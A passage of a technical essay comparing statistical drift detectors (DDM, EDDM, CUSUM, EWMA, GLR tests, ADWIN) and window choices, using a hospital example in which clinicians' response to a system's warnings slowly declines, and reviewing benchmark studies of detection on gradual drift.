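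In the hospital, DDM would take 19 weeks to report the decline after one stable year, 21 weeks after two years, 25 after five and 29 after ten. A longer stable history has a stronger effect on the delay for a jump to 42%, which rises from 8 weeks after one stable year to 16 after five. DDM is also slow without any history. If monitoring starts with the decline, it needs about 26 weeks, because the record low comes from a few weeks of data and has a wide standard error.

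EDDM, the Early Drift Detection Method, tracks the distance between errors, meaning the number of cases from one error to the next. scikit-multiflow's *skmultiflow.drift_detection.EDDM*, the documentation of a software library, gives its purpose as better detection of gradual drift without losing much on abrupt drift. If errors become more frequent, the average distance p′ gets shorter. EDDM adds twice the standard deviation of the distances, s′, and compares the result with the highest value it has reached:

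$$\frac{p'_i+2s'_i}{p'_{\max}+2s'_{\max}}$$

Khan and Sadaoui give the recommended thresholds as 0.95 for a warning and 0.90 for drift.

Those thresholds are fixed ratios, so EDDM responds to relative changes. If a classifier is wrong 5% of the time, the ratio falls to 0.90 when the average error rate since the start reaches about 5.6%. In the hospital, where clinicians ignore half the warnings at first, the average has to reach about 54% for the same drop. EDDM's threshold doesn't tighten as data accumulate, as DDM's does, but new cases are still averaged with all the earlier ones. After a stable year, the smooth decline would trigger EDDM only after about 50 weeks, some 30 weeks after the safety argument failed.

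With little data, the fixed ratio causes the opposite problem. After 30 ignored warnings, the average distance is about 2 with a standard error of 0.26, or 13%, so chance alone can produce a high maximum and then a fall of more than 10% from it. Khan and Sadaoui also describe EDDM as sensitive to noise and prone to false alarms. They still prefer it to DDM for changes at a moderate pace, but prefer DDM for sudden ones. For a slow decline after a long quiet period, DDM does better on the hospital's figures.

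### The same decline through six detectors

The table gives the week of the decline in which each detector would raise an alarm if there were no noise. The decline crosses the line at 42% in week 19.

| Detector | Reference | Decline starts at launch | Decline starts after a stable year |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWMA (λ = 0.1, L = 2.7) | Fixed at 50% | 12 | 12 |
| CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 5) | Fixed at 50% | 13–14 | 13–14 |
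| Page–Hinkley (same k and h) | Average so far | 21–22 | 14 |
| Weekly chart (three standard errors) | Fixed at 50% | 25 | 25 |
| DDM | Lowest error rate so far | 26 | 19 |
| EDDM | Longest average distance so far | 20–22 | About 50 |

The top two detectors use a fixed reference and combine evidence from recent weeks. The weekly chart uses the same reference but does not combine evidence across weeks. DDM and EDDM combine too much evidence, because they give a case from the first day the same weight as one from yesterday.

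Noise can make a real alarm come earlier or later than these weeks, and it helps the weekly chart most. Adding up the chart's chances of an unusually bad week gives an average alarm in week 16 or 17, not week 25. But there is still about a 30% chance that the chart will not have raised an alarm by the end of week 19.

For EWMA the smooth calculation is much closer. Knoth's *Compute ARLs of EWMA control charts under drift* reproduces simulations by Fahmy and Elsayed with the same settings as here and a slope of 0.1 standard errors per observation. Alarms came after 13.0 observations on average, and the smooth calculation also gives 13. For the hospital's slightly steeper slope, the average should be just under 12 weeks. Fahmy and Elsayed's figures imply a standard deviation of about 2.9 observations for single runs, so most alarms in the hospital would come between weeks 9 and 15, and very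 few after week 19. CUSUM should average close to 13 weeks.

With noise included, the weekly chart detects the drift four or five weeks later than the best detectors, instead of thirteen. That delay still matters because it uses up most of the time the hospital has to respond.

A fair comparison also requires similar rates of false alarms. Without drift, the weekly chart would raise one about every 16 years and this CUSUM about every 18. In the simulations that Knoth reproduces, the EWMA chart raised one every 366 observations on average, but it was set to detect changes in both directions. Detecting only declines would roughly double that interval, to about 14 years. Raising the chart's limit from 2.7 to about 2.8 would match the CUSUM's rate, and the chart would still raise an alarm in week 12 on the smooth path. The versions of DDM and EDDM above have no setting for the false alarm rate.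 Ross and colleagues criticise most drift detectors for this, because users need to know how often false alarms occur to judge how seriously to take an alarm.

All these rates assume that the weeks are independent. Bourazas gives an example of a CUSUM with an average of 200 observations between false alarms. The average drops to 38 if each observation has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, and rises to 743 if the correlation is −0.5. Hospital weeks are likely to be positively correlated, since a staff shortage or a difficult group of patients can last for a month. The usual remedy is to predict each week from earlier ones and apply the chart to the prediction errors. But if the prediction model learns from recent data, it may learn the decline as well.

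### What studies of linear trends found

Statisticians have calculated average run lengths under steady slopes since at least the 1980s. *Evaluation of control charts under linear trend* (1991) covers the single-point chart with and without runs rules, CUSUM, EWMA and a generalized chart. Knoth's *Compute ARLs of CUSUM control charts under drift* reproduces CUSUM results from a 2009 comparison by Zou, Liu and Wang, and a companion page reproduces their EWMA results. The 2009 results allow a direct check of the slope formula because one of the CUSUMs has k = 0.5 and h = 5.62. Without drift, both detectors in the table alarm after about 1,730 observations on average.

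| Slope per observation (standard errors) | CUSUM, from the formula | CUSUM, calculated with noise | Total change at that average | EWMA (λ = 0.11), with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15.6 | 14.7 | 1.47 | 13.9 |
| 0.05 | 25.0 | 21.6 | 1.08 | 21.1 |
| 0.01 | 83.5 | 61.8 | 0.62 | 58.8 |
| 0.005 | 147 | 98.6 | 0.49 | 92.6 |
| 0.001 | 606 | 275 | 0.28 | 253 |
| 0.0005 | 1,150 | 412 | 0.21 | 377 |

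The formula is close for slopes like the hospital's, but it increasingly overestimates the detection time for slower ones. It assumes that nothing accumulates until the expected shortfall reaches the allowance. In noisy data, an expected shortfall just below the allowance makes it easier for a run of bad weeks to push the total over the limit. The main conclusion still holds with noise included. A slope 200 times slower takes 28 times as long to detect, and the total change at the alarm is a seventh as large.

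Some of the success at the slowest slopes is luck, because even with no drift, about a fifth of runs would have raised an alarm within 412 observations. Knoth also reproduces Gan's results for EWMA charts with an average of 500 observations between false alarms. At a slope of 0.0001, one of these charts took 460 observations to raise an alarm, hardly fewer than with no drift. An alarm at that point is weak evidence that behaviour has changed, though the change by then is only about a twentieth of a standard error.

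The best settings depend on the slope. Zou, Liu and Wang's results include two other CUSUMs with a similar rate of false alarms. At a slope of 0.1, the CUSUM with an allowance of 0.75 took an average of 14.2 observations to signal, slightly fewer than the 15.4 for an allowance of 0.25. At a slope of 0.001, the averages were 317 and 231. Small EWMA weights are also better for slow slopes. A small allowance or weight therefore suits a hospital that expects very slow adaptation, though it responds more slowly to jumps. The hospital could also run a single-point chart alongside, as Bourazas says people often do in practice, but the second chart would add false alarms.

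A generalized likelihood-ratio test, or GLR test, avoids choosing a slope in advance. For every possible starting week τ, it finds the slope that fits the data since then best, and measures how much better that slope explains them than no change does. On the scale used here, the statistic is

$$G_t=\max_{\tau<t}\frac{\left[\sum_{i=\tau+1}^{t}(i-\tau)z_i\right]^2}{2\sum_{i=\tau+1}^{t}(i-\tau)^2}$$

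counting only sums that point to a decline. A GLR test for jumps is the same except that every factor (i − τ) becomes 1, so all weeks since the supposed change count equally. In the test for slopes, recent weeks count more, because a real slope would have gone furthest by then.

Zou, Liu and Wang compared five schemes: CUSUM, EWMA, a generalized EWMA and the GLR tests for jumps and for slopes. The GLR test for slopes performed best overall when false alarms were very rare. At more practical false alarm rates, the generalized EWMA, which combines many weights instead of relying on one, also gave balanced protection against drifts of different sizes. Han and Tsung (2004) had already proved, in *A generalized EWMA control chart and its comparison with the optimal EWMA*, that it beats the best single-weight EWMA on jumps of any size in the limit of very rare false alarms.

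Such limits can mislead. Han and Tsung (2005) proved that a GLR test beats CUSUM on almost any change that settles at a steady level, but in simulations with about 870 observations between false alarms, CUSUM was still faster for some changes. They attribute this to false alarms not being rare enough for the theory to apply. At one observation a week, 870 observations is almost 17 years, so a hospital would be unlikely to choose a setting that makes false alarms much rarer.

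Testing for the right shape also brings only a modest gain. On a smooth slope that began t weeks ago, the GLR statistic for slopes grows to about b²t³/6, and the statistic for jumps grows to about 4b²t³/27, which is a ninth less. With the same limit for both, the test for slopes would raise an alarm only about 4% sooner, or half a week in the hospital's case. A jump is a crude approximation to a slope, but most of the evidence is that recent weeks are low, and both tests use that.

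The two tests differ more in the estimates they give after an alarm. On a smooth slope, the test for jumps fits best if it places the change a third of the way from the true start to the present. In the hospital, with an alarm in about week 14, it would date the start of the decline to week 4 or 5. *The Design of GLR Control Charts for Process Monitoring*, a dissertation, found that under a true linear drift the GLR chart for slopes was faster than the one for jumps over a wide range of slopes, and estimated the starting point with less bias and less error. The chart for slopes also estimates the slope at the moment of the alarm, which none of the six detectors in the earlier table does. The hospital could use that estimate to work out how many weeks remain before the rate reaches 42%.

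Readers can run part of this comparison on their own data with CRAN's *Statistical Process Control* (2025), a free package for the programming language R that calculates average run lengths under drift for CUSUM and EWMA charts. The package takes the slope in standard errors, so users first have to decide how many observations go into each estimate. In detectors such as ADWIN, which compare an older stretch of data with a newer one, choosing that number is part of the method.

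## Choosing how much of the past to keep

One week of the hospital's data gives the response rate to within about 3.5 points. A year of data gives the average rate to within half a point, but if the rate is falling steadily, that average matches the rate of six months ago. Any estimate of a drifting quantity involves a tradeoff between sampling error and this lag, and the amount of data that works well for estimating the current rate can work poorly for detecting change.

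### The best window for estimating the present

Suppose the hospital averages its last W weeks. If one week's rate has a standard error of σ, the average has a variance of σ²/W. The data in the average are about W/2 weeks old, so if the rate falls by a points a week, the average lags about aW/2 points behind. Adding the variance to the square of the lag gives the expected squared error:

$$E(W)\approx\frac{\sigma^2}{W}+\frac{a^2W^2}{4}$$

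The first term shrinks as the window grows and the second rises. The slope of E is −σ²/W² + a²W/2, and setting it to zero gives the best window:

$$W^*=\left(\frac{2\sigma^2}{a^2}\right)^{1/3}$$

With σ = 3.54 and a = 0.42, that is 5.2 weeks. The table uses the exact average age, (W − 1)/2 weeks, and assumes the decline has lasted the whole window.

| Window | Error from noise | Lag | Typical total error |
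|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 3.5 points | 0 | 3.5 points |
| 5 weeks | 1.6 points | 0.8 points | 1.8 points |
| 12 weeks | 1.0 points | 2.3 points | 2.5 points |
| 26 weeks | 0.7 points | 5.3 points | 5.3 points |

Half a year of data gives a worse estimate of the current rate than last week's data alone.

The best window length changes by a smaller factor than the drift rate. If the decline were ten times slower, the best window would be about 24 weeks, less than five times as long, and the error would fall only by about half. With 20 chart reviews a week instead of 200 clicks, the best window for the original decline would be about 11 weeks. *Drift-Aware LLM Routing with Sparse Contexts and Shared Budgets* (2026) studies a quite different problem, systems that choose among language models, but it also divides the error of a rolling window into sampling error and drift bias, and it finds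 the same two-thirds power of the drift rate.

### Forgetting gradually

A window weights all the weeks inside it equally and ignores earlier ones. Exponential forgetting reduces the weight of old data gradually, as the EWMA chart does. Each week the estimate keeps a share α of its old value, where the forgetting factor α is 1 − λ in the chart's notation. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) gives the estimate's variance for independent data as (1 − α)/(1 + α) times that of a single observation, and its lag on a steady slope as α/(1 − α) periods.

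Those two results let us convert a window into a forgetting factor. A plain window of N weeks has the same variance as a forgetting factor α when N = (1 + α)/(1 − α). Its average age, (N − 1)/2, then equals α/(1 − α), so the lag is the same too. The two methods are therefore equally good on a steady slope, and the hospital's best forgetting factor is about 0.7. The EWMA chart in the detector comparison used 0.9, which corresponds to a 19-week window. That worked well for a comparison with a fixed 50%, but it is far too long for estimating the present.

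W weeks after a jump, a window of W weeks contains nothing from the old state. With exponential weighting at α = 0.7, the old state's influence halves about every two weeks but never quite disappears. However, a window's average can move suddenly when an unusual week drops out of it, even if nothing has happened recently.

*Incremental Roseland* (Schreiber, 2026) shows how much error can result from forgetting too little. The paper's method summarises the shape of a data set that arrives in batches. Schreiber placed points on a circle and rotated their densest region by a fixed angle in each of 200 batches. Without rotation, keeping all the data was best. With a rotation of only 0.002 radians per batch, never forgetting gave about nine times the error of a forgetting factor of 0.9, the best tried. The best factor fell to 0.7 when the rotation was five times faster and to 0.5 when it was 25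 times faster. Using only the latest batch was never best.

In Schreiber's method, a batch's weight shrinks by the square of the factor at each step, so these three factors correspond to windows of about 9.5, 2.9 and 1.7 batches. The two-thirds power predicts that a fivefold increase in speed shortens the window by a factor of 2.9. This prediction fits the first increase well and the second less well, which is unsurprising when the window is only a batch or two long. The best factor also depended on which output Schreiber measured. A pure rotation leaves one set of outputs unchanged, and a longer memory worked better for those.

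Both formulas for the variance assume independent observations. Prati and de Faria checked this assumption with two classifiers that they had stopped updating. With α = 0.98, an average should be as precise as one based on 99 independent cases. On a stream of electricity-market data, the variance was nine times what independence implies, so the average was only as precise as one based on about 11 independent cases. They note that some of this excess may be real drift, which they did not separate from ordinary correlation. On airline data, their formula gave almost no excess. If the hospital estimates its weekly noise from a period in which the rate was already drifting, it will count some of the drift as noise and choose a window that is too long and a threshold that is too loose.

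Late outcomes limit the choice further. If chart reviews take six weeks, the last five weeks contain no reviewed charts. Prati and de Faria fill such gaps with a model's own estimates until the true outcomes arrive, and they warn that when the delay is as long as the window, the result consists only of those estimates. To use real outcomes, the hospital would have to rely on charts six to ten weeks old.

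### When the drift rate is unknown

The formula for the best window needs the slope a, which is usually what the hospital is trying to find out. Recent theory shows how to come close to the best window without knowing the slope.

Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, calculate the average for every possible window, with a margin for noise, and compare it with the averages of all shorter windows. If two averages differ by more than their combined margins, the excess estimates the bias from outdated data in the longer window. The method selects the window with the smallest sum of estimated bias and noise margin. Han and colleagues prove that its error is, up to a logarithmic factor, as small as the best trade-off between drift and noise allows. If the mean moves by at most Δ per period, this gives an error of order Δ^(1/3), which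 is known to be optimal, and the method does not need Δ as an input.

*An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) gives a method that is simpler to run. It starts with the latest observation and keeps doubling the window as long as the last r observations and the last 2r roughly agree. At the first clear disagreement, it stops and keeps the last r. It works even if every observation comes from a slightly different distribution, which makes the drift from one step to the next impossible to measure. If there is no drift, the method uses nearly all the data and loses almost no accuracy by checking.

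A margin has to define "roughly agree". *Adaptive Derivative Estimation via Stein's Unbiased Risk* (2026), which applies the same idea to estimating slopes, states that a larger margin allows more bias and favours longer windows.

In the hospital example, the doubling rule can leave a bias of about 3 points. Suppose the hospital applies the rule in week 19 of the decline, which followed a stable period, with a margin of three standard errors. The averages for the last 8 and last 16 weeks should differ by 1.7 points, within the margin of 2.7, so the window grows to 16 weeks. The averages for the last 16 and last 32 weeks should differ by 2.3 points, more than the margin of 1.9, so the window stays at 16 weeks. The 16-week average is then about 45.2%, although the actual rate has just reached 42%. The margins in Mazzetto and Upfal's proof are much wider, and a rough calculation suggests that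 the window would keep growing through the entire decline if the hospital used them.

This is consistent with the theory, which guarantees an error within a constant or logarithmic factor of the best one. For a hospital with a tolerance of 8 points, a factor of two or three can matter a lot. When a short window and a long one give similar estimates, the bias is too small to distinguish from noise, but it may still be large compared with the tolerance.

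### Comparing recent weeks with the weeks before

Many detectors look for change by comparing two adjacent windows. The hospital might compare the last four weeks with the four before them. The midpoints of these windows are four weeks apart, so if the rate falls steadily by 0.42 points a week, the expected gap between them is 4 × 0.42, or about 1.7 points. The gap is the same in week 10, when the rate is 45.8%, as in week 30, when the rate is 37.4%.

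The difference between two four-week averages has a standard error of 2.5 points, so a threshold of three standard errors is 7.5 points. Each weekly test has about a 1% chance of an alarm during the decline. These chances add up to at most a one-in-six chance of any alarm by week 19, when the safety argument fails. The small gap between the averages disappears within eight weeks of the rate settling at 35%, because both windows then contain the same low rate.

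Longer windows do better. For windows of W weeks the expected gap is aW and its standard error is σ√(2/W), so the ratio between them is

$$\frac{\text{expected gap}}{\text{standard error}}=\frac{a\,W^{3/2}}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}$$

This ratio is exactly 1 at the best window for tracking, where W³ = 2σ²/a², whatever the slope and the noise. If the hospital compares two adjacent windows of that length, the expected gap is therefore one standard error, and a test with a threshold of three standard errors would raise an alarm about 2% of the time. For the expected gap to reach the threshold, each window has to be 11 weeks long, about 2.1 times the length of the best tracking window.

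Twelve-week windows have a threshold of 4.3 points. If a stable period comes before the decline, the expected gap passes that threshold in week 18, just before the safety argument fails. Because of noise, the test has only slightly better than even odds of raising an alarm that week. If the decline starts when the system is launched, the hospital doesn't have two full windows until week 24, which is five weeks too late. This fits the usual advice, which Khan and Sadaoui repeat, that small windows suit sudden drift but may not capture gradual change.

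In *The Window Dilemma*, Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) make a broader objection to comparing windows. They consider a quantity whose mean rises from 0 to 10 over 100 time steps. If a detector cuts that stretch in the middle, the averages of the two halves differ by about 5, half the real change. Moving the cut towards one end describes that end accurately and the other badly, and on a straight slope the two averages still differ by half the total change. In the formal terms of Hinder and colleagues, a sample from a window represents the average of all the distributions inside it, and on a slope that average describes neither end.

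Gower-Winter and colleagues conclude that drift detection is "ill-posed". An alarm shows that two chosen parts of the data look different, but in practice people can rarely check whether the underlying process changed or tell from the alarm how much the change matters. This is a strong criticism of detectors that only report change between recent windows, but it has less force in the hospital, where the 50% comes from validation and the 42% from the safety argument. Whether the current rate is below 42% is a well-defined question, though the answer still depends on the window used to estimate that rate.

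The distance between the windows matters as much as their length. If the hospital compares the last four weeks with a four-week period 18 weeks earlier, the expected gap is 7.6 points, just above the threshold. Comparing the last four weeks with the fixed 50% works better because a fixed reference adds no noise from recent weeks. The threshold falls to 5.3 points, and the smooth decline triggers an alarm in week 15.

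### When a baseline follows the decline

A CUSUM with a fixed target detects the hospital's decline in week 13 or 14. Staff who want a baseline that adjusts to seasons and staffing may replace the fixed 50% target with an exponentially weighted average. Each week the baseline moves a fraction w of the way towards that week's rate, where w is 1 minus the forgetting factor.

The effect on a steady decline follows from one observation. When the gap between the new rate and the previous baseline is g, the baseline falls by wg. As long as that is less than the weekly fall in the rate, the gap widens. It stops widening when the baseline falls as fast as the rate does, so that wg = a, and the gap settles at

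$$g=\frac{a}{w}$$

In standard errors this is b/w, with b = 0.119 for the hospital. CUSUM subtracts its allowance k from every weekly shortfall, so the expected statistic never builds up if

$$\frac{b}{w}<k$$

With k = 0.5, this holds for any w above about 0.24. The table shows the results with the usual limit, h = 5, for a noiseless decline after a stable period. The allowance is 1.8 points.

| Baseline weight w | Gap settles at | Alarm |
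|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed at 50%) | Keeps growing | Week 13–14 |
| 0.05 | 8.4 points | Week 16 |
| 0.1 | 4.2 points | Week 20 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 points | None during the decline |
| 0.3 | 1.4 points | Never, however long the decline lasts |

A weight of 0.3 best tracks the hospital's current rate. A weight of 0.2 fails for a different reason. The gap exceeds the allowance, but by so little that the statistic would need about 65 weeks to reach its limit, and the decline ends after 36 weeks.

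The same condition applies to a plain moving average. If the baseline is the average of the previous seven weeks or fewer, the expected statistic doesn't build up. With a two-month average, it builds up so slowly that an alarm would take more than a year. Page–Hinkley doesn't have this problem because each new week changes its average of all the weeks so far by less than the week before did, so the gap can keep growing.

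For any fixed weight, a slow enough decline escapes detection. With w = 0.1, that means any decline slower than about 0.18 points a week. A decline just under that speed uses up the whole 8-point tolerance in about 46 weeks, while the expected statistic stays near zero. A series of small adaptations can therefore invalidate the safety argument without steadily pushing the detector towards an alarm. A fixed target prevents this, because the shortfall from it keeps growing as long as the decline continues.

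The condition describes the expected statistic, but actual data are noisy, so chance alarms still occur. They are most common near the boundary, where an average week leaves the statistic unchanged and a run of bad weeks can carry it over the limit. By a rough calculation, a hospital would get an alarm in about three out of ten such declines with w = 0.24, and in fewer than one out of ten with w = 0.3.

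These alarms are easy to dismiss. Staff who investigate one would find a few bad weeks and a baseline only one or two points above the current rate, just as they would after a false alarm. They might reasonably conclude that nothing had changed and restart the statistic. To recognise the alarm as real, they would have to compare the current rate with the rate from validation, which the monitor no longer uses.

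### ADWIN: a window that sets its own length

Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, introduced a detector called ADWIN so that users would not have to guess how quickly their data change. It keeps a window of recent observations and lets the data determine the length. For each new observation it does the following:

1. It adds the observation to the window, which then holds n observations.
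2. It considers every way to split the window into an older part with n₀ observations and a newer part with n₁, and compares the averages of the two parts.
3. If the averages differ by at least the threshold below for any split, it drops the oldest data and tests again, until no split fails.

$$\varepsilon_{\text{cut}}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n_0}+\frac{1}{n_1}\right)\ln\frac{4n}{\delta}}$$

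The logarithm makes the threshold stricter to allow for the number of splits. A more efficient version summarises the data in blocks and tests only the splits between blocks.

ADWIN has two guarantees. If the mean has been constant throughout the window, the chance that ADWIN shortens the window at a given step is at most δ. If the window can be split into two parts whose true averages differ by more than twice the threshold for that split, then with probability at least 1 − δ, ADWIN cuts the window back to the newer part or less. Neither guarantee covers differences between one and two times the threshold.

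ADWIN limits the chance of a false alarm to δ at each step, not over a whole year, and the hospital has 200 steps a week. Prati and de Faria make the same point about their own detector. They simulate data without drift and set the threshold so that only 5% of complete runs contain a false alarm. ADWIN's threshold is conservative, so false alarms should be much rarer than δ per step, but its guarantee alone gives the hospital no useful limit for a year.

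In Bifet and Gavaldà's example of slow change, the mean falls from 0.8 to 0.2 over 1,000 steps. ADWIN begins to cut its window about 200 steps into the fall, when the mean has already dropped by 0.12, a fifth of the total change. Whether that is early enough depends on how much drift is tolerable, which ADWIN has no setting for.

With δ = 0.2% and a smooth decline after a stable year, ADWIN would first cut the hospital's window in week 22, three weeks after the safety argument fails. Common software uses a somewhat lower threshold based on the observed variance, and would make the cut in about week 19. Without a stable period, the window contains only the decline, and the averages on either side of any split differ by only half of the total change. The first cut then comes in week 34, or week 29 with the lower threshold. The second guarantee would not apply until such a decline had lasted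 about a year.

A slower decline takes longer to cause a cut, but the rate falls less before the cut comes. If the decline started at launch with a tenth of the hospital's slope, the first cut would come after about 160 weeks, when the rate had fallen by 6.7 points and was still within the tolerance. ADWIN's window keeps growing until there is enough evidence for a cut, so a steady drift can't stay below its threshold forever. In this respect ADWIN is more like a CUSUM with a fixed target than one with a moving baseline. Even so, when a decline starts at launch, the first cut comes before the rate leaves the tolerance only if the rate falls by less than about 0.07 points a week.

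In the case with a stable year, the first cut also removes only about nine weeks of the oldest data, because that is enough for every split to pass again. This leaves the window's average at about 48%, although the current rate is below 41%. If the decline continues, ADWIN keeps cutting, and the window settles at about 33 weeks, with an average roughly 7 points above the current rate.

ADWIN can therefore serve as an alarm or as a way to keep an estimate current, and Bifet and Gavaldà tested both uses with a simple classifier. In one, ADWIN monitored the classifier's errors and signalled when the model needed revision. In the other, they put it inside the classifier to keep its probabilities up to date. The second use is silent tracking, in which the estimates follow the data without anyone being alerted. That may be what a spam filter needs. The hospital's dashboard would always show a reasonably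 recent response rate, but the original 50% would gradually disappear from the data behind it.

A classifier's accuracy is little evidence that its change detector finds real changes. Gower-Winter and colleagues observe that detectors that signal more often tend to produce more accurate classifiers, up to a point, probably because each signal leads to retraining on recent data. That retraining can improve a classifier even if the signals don't correspond to real changes.

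A hospital that uses ADWIN should record every cut as an alarm, especially the first. It should also compare the average with the fixed 42% line, but that comparison isn't enough by itself, because in a decline that begins at launch the average doesn't fall below 42% until about week 36. The window's length is also worth plotting, because it keeps growing when behaviour is stable, apart from occasional false cuts. A window that stays at 33 weeks for months is a sign that the response rate is still changing.

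## Testing the monitor on slow drifts

The hospital's alarm times so far come from calculations that assume the weeks are independent and the decline follows a straight line. The hospital can check them by adding a decline of known size and speed to its own records and seeing when the monitor raises an alarm. Researchers compare detectors in a similar way, but most of their tests use jumps or short transitions, and their results partly conflict.

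### Adding a known decline to real records

Real records seldom show when a change began, so it is hard to measure how late an alarm came. Artificial data have known change points but may not look much like real data. Ross and colleagues wanted to test gradual drift, but found that most standard artificial streams contained only abrupt changes, while others drifted constantly, leaving no stable period for counting false alarms. They modified two streams so that each stayed stable at first and then slowly switched its labels.

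An injection test puts a known change into real records. The hospital takes weeks from a stable period, when clinicians acted on a share p₀ of warnings, and relabels some of the warnings they acted on as ignored. To lower the rate to p_t in week t, it relabels each of these warnings with probability

$$q_t=1-\frac{p_t}{p_0}$$

In week 19 of the simulated decline, the rate is 42%, down from 50%, which is a relative drop of 1 − 42/50, or 16%. The effects of holidays and staff shortages stay in the data. For each run, the hospital records whether an alarm came before the decline began, whether one came before the rate reached 42%, how many weeks the alarm took, and how far the rate had fallen by then.

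The injected change should resemble the way people change. Maaradji, Dumas and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Sudden and Gradual Drifts in Business Processes from Execution Traces*, describe how employees' exceptions to a procedure can turn into workarounds and then norms. They also describe an insurer that introduces a new check for small, short-term claims and later extends it to all claims. The hospital could likewise inject the same overall decline in several ways: a little in every clinician, one clinician at a time, or in one type of warning first. The test should also include sudden changes, especially if the monitor is meant to identify the kind of drift. Maaradji and colleagues report that an earlier method for finding gradual drifts labelled sudden drifts as gradual when the data contained only sudden ones.

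### Matching false alarms first

Lowering any detector's threshold can shorten its delay but also cause more false alarms, so a short delay means little without the false alarm rate. *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* (2025) defines a perfect detector as one with no false alarms and no delay.

To compare detectors fairly, Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, ran each one on streams without drift, looked for a setting that gave no false alarms, and then measured misses and delays on separate streams. None of the settings tried for DDM or EDDM eliminated false alarms, and at its default settings DDM raised a false alarm in 80% of the runs without drift. Page–Hinkley had a setting that gave no false alarms, but at that setting it missed every change in one family of streams.

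A threshold should be tested on different data from those used to choose it, because it can fit chance features of the original data. When Oda tested a reimplementation of the WATCH detector on five fresh streams without drift, two triggered alarms at every threshold tried. An error-free result also needs many runs to be convincing. Oda's own method made no errors in 40 runs, but its true error rate could still be about 9%.

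### Fourteen detectors on seven real data sets

The benchmark that Cerqueira and colleagues presented at the KDD conference in August 2026 injects changes into real data, including electricity prices, gas sensor readings and road surface measurements. The seven data sets contain between 8,563 and 100,000 cases. In each trial, the researchers shuffled the cases, picked a random starting point between 50% and 80% of the way through, and applied one of four changes from there on:

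- **Class prior:** they dropped some of the cases that belonged to one class.
- **Class swap:** they relabelled one class as another.
- **Feature permutation:** they rearranged the inputs, in the same way for every later case.
- **Feature filtering:** they dropped cases in which one input exceeded its earlier median.

In the abrupt version, the change applied to every case from the starting point. In the gradual version, the chance that it applied to a given case rose steadily from 0 to 1 over 500 to 2,500 cases, depending on the data set. Each detector went through 50 trials of each combination, for a total of 2,800 runs. Most detectors monitored the errors of a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that learns from one case at a time. Cerqueira and colleagues chose each detector's settings on six data sets and tested them on the seventh, to avoid tuning the detector on its own test data.

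They scored detectors by precision (the share of alarms that were correct), recall (the share of changes detected) and F1, which combines the two and is high only when both are. Most detectors had a lower median F1 on gradual drifts. SEED and STEPD, two detectors that compare recent errors with older ones, were the most consistent across the benchmark. The other detectors' ranks changed unevenly, as the table shows. Each rank is an average over the seven data sets, and 1 is the best.

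| Detector and change | Rank, abrupt | Rank, gradual | Recall, abrupt | Recall, gradual | Precision, gradual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMA, feature filtering | 9.0 | 3.9 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| DDM, class prior | 6.0 | 4.7 | 0.29 | 0.89 | 0.08 |
| SEED, feature permutation | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.33 |
| ADWIN, feature permutation | 7.6 | 11.2 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| ABCD, feature filtering | 8.1 | 11.7 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

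GMA, a relative of EWMA, had the best average rank of all 14 detectors on gradual feature filtering, yet about 93% of its alarms were false. It already detected nearly every abrupt change and had little room to improve, so it ranked higher on gradual changes mainly because other detectors got worse. STEPD's recall on feature filtering, for example, fell from 0.36 when the change was abrupt to 0.19 when it was gradual. SEED's rank on feature permutation stayed at 2.7 even though its F1 fell from 0.61 to roughly 0.5, an estimate based on its average precision and recall.

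The scoring rule also favours detectors that raise many alarms. An alarm counts as correct if it comes during the transition or within an equally long period after it, so a gradual drift has a scoring window twice as long as an abrupt one. If a detector raised alarms at random, its precision would be the window's share of the stream. By a rough calculation, that share averages 5.5% for abrupt drifts and 11% for gradual ones. GMA's precision was between 5% and 8% throughout, so its alarms carried little or no information about when a change happened. The longer window may also explain part of DDM's higher recall on gradual drifts.

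### Why other studies disagree

*How to Sustainably Monitor ML-Enabled Systems?* (Omar, Bogner and colleagues, 2024) compared the accuracy and energy use of seven detectors. Five had a better true-alarm rate on gradual drift than on abrupt drift. ADWIN's rate was 51% on abrupt drift and 58% on gradual drift, and that of HDDM_W, which compares weighted averages of errors, was 59.7% and 60.0%. KSWIN, which compares recent data with older data in a sliding window, had the largest difference, falling from 93% on abrupt drift to 57% on gradual drift. Four of the seven, including DDM and Page–Hinkley, stayed below 10% on both.

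The design gave detectors an advantage on gradual drift. Omar and colleagues started monitoring at case 8,500 and stopped each run at the first alarm, so an early false alarm ruled out a true one. The abrupt drift came at case 10,000, but the gradual drift began at 9,500, so false alarms could occur during 1,000 stable cases instead of 1,500. ADWIN raised 136 false alarms in its 300 abrupt runs. If these came at a steady rate before the drift, the shorter stable period alone should have reduced them to about 99 in the gradual runs. There were 118, so ADWIN's better result is no evidence that gradual drift is easier to detect. The 300 runs were also ten repeats of 30 combinations of data set and classifier, so small differences between percentages mean little.

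In *Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?*, Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues (2022) tested gradual drifts with transitions lasting from 500 to 20,000 cases. They ran these tests only on detectors that had never missed an abrupt drift, which excluded DDM and EDDM. For the detectors that monitor errors, transitions of up to 1,000 cases caused no false alarms. At 10,000 and 20,000 cases, the share of supposedly drift-free batches with an alarm reached as much as 100%, although delays hardly changed. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues doubt that such detectors are suitable for practical use.

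Some of those false alarms may have been correct detections. The researchers generated their data with MOA, whose standard tool for gradual drift spreads the transition around a midpoint. With a transition width of 20,000 cases, about 27% of cases would already come from the new state 5,000 cases before the midpoint, compared with practically none at a width of 1,000. If the researchers treated the midpoint as the start of the drift, they would have counted early detections of a real change as false alarms.

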